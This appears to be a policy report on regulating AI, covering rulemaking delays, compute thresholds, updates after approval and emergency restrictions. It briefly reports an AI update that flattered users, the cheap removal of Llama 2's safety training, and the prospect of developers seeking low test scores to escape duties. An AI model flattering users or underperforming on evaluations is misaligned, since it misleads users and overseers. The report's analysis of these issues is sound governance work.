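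A final rule would have been harder to remove. Trump could still have revoked the order on his first day, but the reporting duty would have stayed in force until Commerce repealed it or Congress canceled it. Slow rulemaking is therefore a political risk as well as a delay, because a president who takes 15 months to get halfway may leave no lasting rule.

The January 2024 survey worked much faster. The same statute allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Commerce sent its questions 88 days after the order. If the government mainly wants to know what a few companies are doing, it can demand the first answers directly, without writing a rule. But a single survey goes out of date quickly, and a later administration can choose not to send another.

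### Drafting rules with AI

Agencies have begun to use AI for rulemaking, and some officials expect it to save a lot of time. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said the rule only had to be "good enough" and that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce the text.

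So far this is only a goal. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the actual legal requirements. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

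Other agencies use AI for narrower jobs. The Treasury has a tool that finds rules to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), quoting a Bloomberg report, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses an AI tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposal. This probably saves time, because sorting thousands of comments by hand is slow. But companies and campaigners can use AI too, and may send agencies many more comments to sort.

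The larger time savings could come before the proposal, where GAO found much of the delay. AI could help to search the evidence, estimate costs and compare alternatives, and more recent models should do this better than the one in the demonstration. But AI can't shorten the periods that exist to give other people time. Even if an agency could do all of its own work on a major rule instantly, the process would still take about ten months: 60 days for comments, 60 days before the rule takes effect, and six months for two full White House reviews. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in that time.

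Using AI to draft rules faster may also prolong the lawsuits over them. A court expects an agency to explain why it chose one option over another, and officials may be unable to explain a conclusion that came from a model. The Center for Progressive Reform points to a related problem at the federal housing and consumer-finance agencies, which use an AI tool called SweetREX. Rulemaking depends on publicly stated reasons, but private contractors build many such systems and may not have to reveal how they work. If a judge sent a rule back because the AI had invented a study or ignored an important comment, the agency could lose more time than it had saved.

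Experienced staff can catch such mistakes, but fewer of these employees remained at the Department of Transportation. ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office.

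## Defining what the rule covers

Nobody can enforce a law on "dangerous AI models" until somebody has settled which models those are. A company wants to know whether the law covers its model before it pays for a training run, and an official may have to prove in court that it does. Legislators therefore choose a trigger, a fact that both sides can check and that brings a model or a developer under the law. California's SB 53 lists criteria for a good definition (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*): developers should be able to apply it before they train or deploy a model, it should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, add that a definition should still work when companies relabel their activities to escape it.

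### Why legislators chose training compute

Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold, which applies duties to models trained with more than a set amount of training compute. A developer knows this amount roughly in advance, because it determines how many chips the company needs and for how long. Most language models need about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in their training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total was

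$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

An inspector could check such a figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 standard tests. Ho and colleagues expect each tenfold increase in compute to add about the same amount of capability within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way. The relationship is much looser between models from different companies or years.

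### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, but can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as systemic risks.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. All developers of such models have some duties, and the most demanding apply to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

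New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that identified large developers by their spending on training. The enacted version uses the same two thresholds as California's law and takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations.

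### Too many models above the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had crossed the EU's line of 10^25 operations, and 2 had crossed 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The forecast assumes that the computing power used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40% of it will go into training models for release, and that developers will keep dividing that share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Models well behind the best would then cross a line that only the leading models used to reach. At the median forecast, an office that had planned for 30 models would have more than five times as many to supervise.

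The number of models that EU law covers will differ somewhat, because the forecast includes models that nobody offers in Europe and leaves out those that companies make by modifying another firm's model.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend, so an agency could hire enough staff to handle them. But a company would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret, and a dangerous model would fall outside the rules just because somebody had trained a much bigger one.

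### Frontier models below the line

The opposite failure had already happened by December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

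According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the training that follows the original run, as California's does, so a different way of counting doesn't explain this. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on the same post guessed that Anthropic's largest models were above the threshold.

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained even one model above 10^26, but it requires a transparency report only when the developer releases a model that is itself above that line. Anthropic could therefore release the best model in the world without having to publish a report on it, if that model were below the line. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for a less forthcoming developer. A newcomer that kept every model below 10^26 would not be covered at all. The EU's lower line would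 still cover any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26.

Anthropic's case is probably not unique. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier. Yet GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about a year of normal progress on the scale that Ho and colleagues built.

Kaplan's disclosure also casts some doubt on the forecast of 45 to 148 models above 10^26. Kumar and Manning took their compute figures from a public database and assumed that developers would keep putting a large share of their chips into very large training runs. If companies can get better models without doing so, fewer models will exceed the threshold, and the count will be a less useful guide to how many dangerous models exist.

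### How fast a compute threshold decays

If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes, after *t* years,

$$\frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}$$

Ho and colleagues put *g* at about 6. In their model, capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer that only wants to keep *C* constant can therefore divide its compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

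*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which implies a lower *g* of about 2.8. At the high end, Ho and colleagues get 20 if they estimate *k* from the Llama 3.1 models alone.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
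|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the training compute needed for a capability exactly at California's threshold would fall almost to the EU's in two years. After three years at the central rate, the compute needed would be about one-eightieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

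The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while the later one used tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Newer techniques, like training a model to reason step by step, may help more on those tests.

The result also depends heavily on *k*, because if extra compute helps only a little, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Each Llama family in the data had just four models, and the researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gave a much lower *k* than the others. Once they allow for this, the annual gain could be anything from none to fiftyfold. They also assume the same rate for small and large models, but don't have enough data to check this. If outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used for recent models, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, algorithms have probably improved faster than the central estimate.

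How much the decay matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Legislators who mainly want to watch the newest and strongest models can tolerate older capabilities falling below it. But instructions for a biological weapon are as dangerous from a cheap model as from an expensive one. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That may happen soon in some fields. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

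### What training compute leaves out

A model can become more capable without any further training. Its developer can connect it to a web browser, a code editor or other copies of itself, or let it spend more computation on each answer. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain computer system on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

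$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The attacker doesn't need to judge the attempts either, because a successful one is obvious. The additional computation may be large, but none of it counts toward a training threshold.

Distillation is another way around the compute count. A developer trains a large model and then teaches a smaller one to imitate its output, so the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, and noted that companies often don't disclose which models are distilled. The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data.

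Fine-tuning is harder to handle when another company does it. California counts what the original developer adds, but a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may know little about how much compute went into it before. (Changes to a model that a regulator has already approved raise separate problems.)

### Other possible triggers

Each alternative to training compute avoids some of these failures and has others of its own.

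| Trigger | Who measures it | How a company could avoid it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before training | Distill a larger model, or use more computation after training | Loses a factor of ten in about 9 to 27 months |
| Tested capability | The developer or an outside tester, after training | Test with poor tools or few attempts | Individual tests can become too easy within a few years |
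| Company revenue or spending | Accountants | Delay sales, or move work to a partner | Slowly for revenue, faster for the cost of a model |
| Type of use | Usually the seller, who states the purpose | Describe the purpose narrowly | Slowly, until an unlisted use appears |
| A line that an agency can update | The agency, mostly with developers' data | Lobby or sue to delay a change | Depends on how often the agency acts |

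Tested capability comes closest to what legislators worry about. If-then commitments, which set in advance the measure that will apply once a model reaches a given capability or risk level, usually rely on these tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

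Testing a model's abilities takes time and money, and it can begin only once the model exists. A developer therefore can't know before training whether the rule will apply, and its staff may already be using the model by the time the results arrive. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that rules based on abilities depend on accurate evaluations, which were "not on track" to fill that role. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

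Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model in 2020 scored 43.9% on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and companies later stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly could not score much above 93%. Companies have so far mostly wanted their models to score well on such tests, but they would have a reason to want low scores if high ones brought legal duties.

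In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, pretraining loss would reflect improvements in the algorithms used in that stage. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also have to make every company measure loss on the same text.

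Company size is easier to verify, since large companies already have audited accounts. A rule based on size can also cover everything a developer does, including very efficient models that fall below any compute threshold and models used only internally. In 2025, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest developers as companies, identified by their research spending. Their proposal looks stronger since Kaplan's disclosure.

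A revenue threshold is a weaker version of the same idea. California's SB 53 had a threshold of $100 million in July 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators raised it to $500 million by September. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and still not count as a large developer. A threshold based on research spending would cover it. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

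A threshold based on the cost of one model becomes outdated much as a compute threshold does. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have valued computation at the average market price of cloud computing, so that a company couldn't report a low cost just because it owned its chips. But according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. As general prices rose, that would have raised the threshold while the cost of a given capability was falling. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a $100 million model would cost about $2.8 million to match two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

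Rules based on use work best where the harm comes from the use. A law on hiring software doesn't need to distinguish between a large model and a simple formula if both reject qualified applicants. But these rules can rely too heavily on how the seller describes the system. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can conclude that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed field such as hiring, if the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". Rules based on use also work poorly for a frontier model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has sold it for any use.

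Legislators can combine triggers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter, with closer examination to decide which models need strict rules. If the first duty is only to send in some test results, catching harmless models matters much less than missing dangerous ones, which is a reason to set the filter well below 10^26. California may go further. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those standards would not need a threshold, but their cost to small companies would become a much bigger question.

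### Who may move the line

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold without a new law. It can also designate individual models, which may be more useful because it can then cover one very efficient model without also covering many ordinary ones. But the Commission still has to find out that the model is unusually capable, and the developer will normally know first.

California considered a similar arrangement. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition by rulemaking, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill. According to the California Assembly analysis of the September version, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on whom the law should cover. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the department's first recommendations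 as due on January 1, 2027, with new ones due each year after.

Keeping the decision with elected legislators protects companies from an agency that might suddenly expand its own authority, but it takes longer. If the legislature adopted the first recommendations during 2027, the new definition would ordinarily apply from January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed the law. By then, algorithms would have become over 50 times as efficient, according to the central estimate.

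Legislators could instead write a statute that lowers the threshold automatically each year, but they would have to choose a rate. After three years, a threshold divided by 2.8 each year would be about 350 times higher than one divided by 20 each year, and both rates come from published research. An agency could correct a wrong rate as better data arrived, if developers had to report how much compute they used. Kaplan disclosed that information voluntarily, and only for most of one company's models.

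## Keeping a rule valid when the product changes after approval

A government approves the version of a product that was tested. A brake or a pill can stay the same for years, but software makers fix faults, retrain models on new data and connect them to new tools, sometimes every few weeks. Some models could also keep learning while people use them. Requiring a new approval for every change makes users wait for improvements and repairs, while a permanent approval may soon apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

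### The queue for review

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company finishes a new version of its software every two weeks and an agency takes 90 days to review each one. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, has a 90-day goal for its most common type of medical device review, though the clock stops while the maker answers questions.) The average number of versions under review is the review time divided by the time between versions:

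$$\frac{90}{14} \approx 6.4$$

Six or seven versions are therefore always awaiting approval, and the newest one customers can use is at least 90 days old. Each version builds on earlier ones, so if the agency rejects one, the company may have to rework the six that came after it.

This assumes the agency can review all the versions at once. If its staff could review only one at a time, they would finish about four a year while 26 arrived, and the queue would grow by about 22 a year.

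| Arrangement | Submissions under review | Wait for a finished change |
|---|---|---|
| Every version, 90-day review | 6 or 7 | 90 days |
| Every version, 30-day review | 2 or 3 | 30 days |
| Six versions bundled, 90-day review | 1 or 2 | 90 to 160 days |
| Six versions bundled, 30-day review | 0 or 1 | 30 to 100 days |

Shorter reviews help everyone, provided 30 days is long enough to find the problems. Bundling saves the agency work because the agency examines only the last of the six versions. But the oldest change in the bundle waits up to 160 days, which is dangerous if that change fixes a security hole. It is also harder to tell which change caused a bundle to fail.

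Most agencies avoid such a queue by reviewing only important changes. The company is usually the first to decide which changes are important.

### Advance plans for medical devices

The FDA traditionally approved AI devices in a fixed form. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 devices through 567 FDA approvals up to mid-2023. Makers reported updates to 101 of them, but retrained the model on new data in only six cases. More often they added a function, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. The median time between approvals was 17 months. The approval procedure was probably not the only reason makers retrained so rarely, since new data is expensive and a new feature is easier to sell.

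In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve future changes together with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three documents. Take an invented example, a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays:

- The description of modifications lists what will change. The maker might plan to retrain the program on images from two new brands of scanner.
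- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test, with pass marks fixed in advance. The new version might have to catch at least 92% of collapsed lungs at every test hospital, using patients whose images played no part in the training.
- The impact assessment covers what could go wrong, such as more false alarms for older patients, and how the tests would reveal it.

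If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the retrained program under it without asking again, but only if the program passes.

The maker also can't use this plan to add pneumonia detection, because the plan doesn't list it. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that a plan may include slight changes to the intended use, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. The same applies if the maker carries out a listed change in a way that differs from the plan. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

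The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original device and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

Using both comparisons prevents a slow decline. Suppose a program initially catches 95% of cases, and each update is allowed to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates it could be down to 90%, although no single step looked serious. A fixed minimum prevents this. The FDA applies similar reasoning to new products. A maker can often get a device cleared by showing it is equivalent to one already on sale, but if the older device has a plan for later changes, the comparison must use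 the version from before those changes.

The plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized that year, or about 17%, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The true share may differ somewhat, because *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 235 authorizations for 2024. The share may also have risen since then, because the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024. Authorizations reached 335 in 2025, which gives the agency more reason to want fewer repeat submissions. None of these figures measure whether patients do better with devices that have a plan.

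An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why the choice of test patients matters. They trained models at one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, then tested them at others. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher risk score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model from the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on patients from a Boston hospital. After retraining on 5,000 of the Boston hospital's images, it scored 0.883 there, but its score on the original hospital's patients fell from 0.835 to 0.691.

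If the plan had required testing the update only in Boston, the update would have been approved for both hospitals. The researchers used a simple retraining method, and mixing in images from the original hospital would probably have prevented some of the loss. But the maker would have to know about the problem when it wrote the plan.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, the provider does this check itself. It must repeat the check after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains in detail. (The think tank that published the paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules on updates.)

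A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original check and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider and takes over the duties. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's method, except that for most stand-alone systems no outside body reviews the list of changes before the system goes on sale. A provider therefore has a reason to describe the expected changes as broadly as it can.

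Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, which could change the rankings a lot even though the product looks the same to the retailer.

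A change to one system can also cause harm through another that nobody modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second, which relies partly on that estimate, to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. If the first program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, its estimates may become more accurate, but the alarms may go off too late because the second maker tested them with the old estimates. Both makers have followed the rules, and neither necessarily knows about the problem.

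Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, since companies might otherwise stop improving their systems. To catch small changes that add up to a large one, he suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. The guidelines are less urgent because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

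However, the transition rules may discourage companies from improving old systems. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk duties will cover systems already in service when the duties take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company can therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old system unchanged, even if a newer design would treat people more fairly.

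General-purpose models come under different rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), treat everything a developer does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so an update doesn't need its own paperwork or have to wait for approval. In return, developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. This approach depends heavily on developers noticing when an update has made a model more dangerous.

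According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document only its changes, although with a systemic-risk model it must also notify the Commission and manage the risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use as much compute to modify Llama 3.1 as the EU considers a sign of systemic risk in a new model, and still not count as a provider.

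The one-third threshold spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers, but a dangerous modification can be very cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 per model. Under the guidelines, the threshold is indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission therefore has some room to act against a cheap but dangerous modification if it learns of it.

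### Waymo's cars

Driverless taxis are a good test of the opposite approach, in which officials check the results after a company changes its product. No federal agency approves driving software before it is used on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits that it can later restrict.

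A recall of driverless taxis can be just a software update. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software misjudged where it would go. Waymo had corrected the software across its fleet by mid-January, before it filed the recall of 444 cars in February 2024. A 90-day review of the correction before release would have left the fault in those cars until spring.

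But a quick update may not solve the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least five such incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. By November 30, 2026, Waymo had issued two more recalls, both on the same day, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

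On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the agency found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after Waymo cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. In a widely shared video, another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including areas in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the California order didn't apply. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

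The DMV's order restricts where Waymo's cars can drive, whatever software they run, so it stays valid when the software is updated. To lift the restriction, though, officials will have to decide whether a particular version is good enough, and Waymo will probably replace that version soon afterwards.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to the same roads. The miles also come from several years of software versions and mostly from city streets, since Waymo opened freeways to the public only in November 2025. The figure is therefore strong evidence that the service has been safe on average, but weak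 evidence about how the current version handles a closed freeway lane. According to Waymo, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the injury figures.

A simple calculation shows what officials can learn from cars on the road that they couldn't learn from tests. If a dangerous situation comes up once every *N* miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in *m* miles is

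$$1 - e^{-m/N}$$

Suppose a company tests new software for 100,000 miles, and the software mishandles something that happens once in a million miles. The test has about a 10% chance of running into it. If the whole fleet then drives 4 million miles a week, the chance in the first week is 98%. (The mileages are invented. A company can improve its odds by simulating rare situations, but only those it has thought of or recorded.)

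Monitoring works less well for the rarest harms. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States. If the imaginary company replaced its software every four weeks, each version would drive 16 million miles. A version as deadly as human drivers would have an 82% chance of killing nobody before the next one replaced it. Regulators therefore need reports of near misses and traffic violations, which are frequent enough to reveal a bad version while it is still in use.

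### Why advance plans fit general-purpose models badly

The maker of the X-ray program knows what its next update should improve and can say in advance how to test it. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only after training it, and users may discover more. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents the FDA's plans as the key to regulating medical AI that changes itself, but officials can judge even such a system against its medical purpose.

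OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. An FDA-style plan that didn't list flattery as a risk would also have let the update through.

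A pass mark is also difficult to set without a single intended use. The harm from missing a collapsed lung is fairly clear, so experts can argue about whether a score of 92% is enough. A general-purpose assistant may summarize contracts and compare job applicants, and a score good enough for one task may be much too low for the other. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment to compare a modified version against. If the developer adds tools and lets the system plan its own work, the system may even take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

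The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this. Mayer Brown reports that a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A provider can exclude them in its terms, but this doesn't change what the system can do or reliably stop a personnel department from using it that way.

A more basic problem is that an improvement in a general-purpose model can also be a danger. X-ray software that finds more collapsed lungs without raising more false alarms is simply better. But a model that gets better at finding software faults becomes more useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. A plan for such a model would need upper limits as well as minimum scores. For example, the developer might have to stop and ask for a new review if an updated model could complete a simulated attack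 on a company's network. This could work for dangers that people already know how to test for, but it would miss abilities that nobody expected. A review before release can miss them too, but officials can at least choose their tests after seeing the new model, whereas the tests in a plan must be chosen before that model exists.

### Models that learn after release

In early 2026, general-purpose models that keep learning from their users were still mainly a research goal. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported in January that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild", as Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, put it. The article calls this recursive self-improvement, but the two are different. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations usually save notes and reread them later, which leaves the model's parameters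 unchanged. Their behavior can still change as the notes accumulate, so a tester with a new account may not see what a long-time user sees.

Narrower products have come closer. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took up to two hours. At that rate, the company could release more than 1,000 versions in the time a 90-day review takes. A bad suggestion usually wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, so nobody has much reason to demand such a review, but the same method could train a model that gives medical advice.

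The FDA's plans can cover devices that update themselves automatically. The agency approves the learning procedure and its limits rather than each result, and the device must run the agreed tests on itself before it adopts a change. This is reasonable as long as the tests cover what matters. Monitoring becomes harder if each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, which the experiment with chest X-rays suggests could make the copies more accurate. Officials would then have to monitor hundreds of slightly different products, and each might be used on too few patients to reveal a rare fault.

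## Intervening in an emergency

Ordinary rulemaking takes years, but a government can stop a product within days if a law already gives some official the power. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash of such a plane in five months. Congress had given the agency emergency powers decades earlier. The agency published its order and reasons, and ended the grounding 20 months later, after Boeing changed the flight-control software. When an AI model alarmed US officials in June 2026, they had no comparable law for AI, so they used an export law.

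### The voluntary review order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to shut those systems down.

The White House drafted an executive order in response and invited AI executives to see the president sign it in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House then abruptly postponed the order. President Trump worried that it would hold back innovation. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days.

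The version that Trump signed on June 2 was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. It gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, so the process was due at the start of August.

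The order didn't specify what would happen if the government still objected when the 30 days ended. Since participation was voluntary, the developer could presumably release the model anyway.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

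Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticized the letter for giving no specifics about the danger. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

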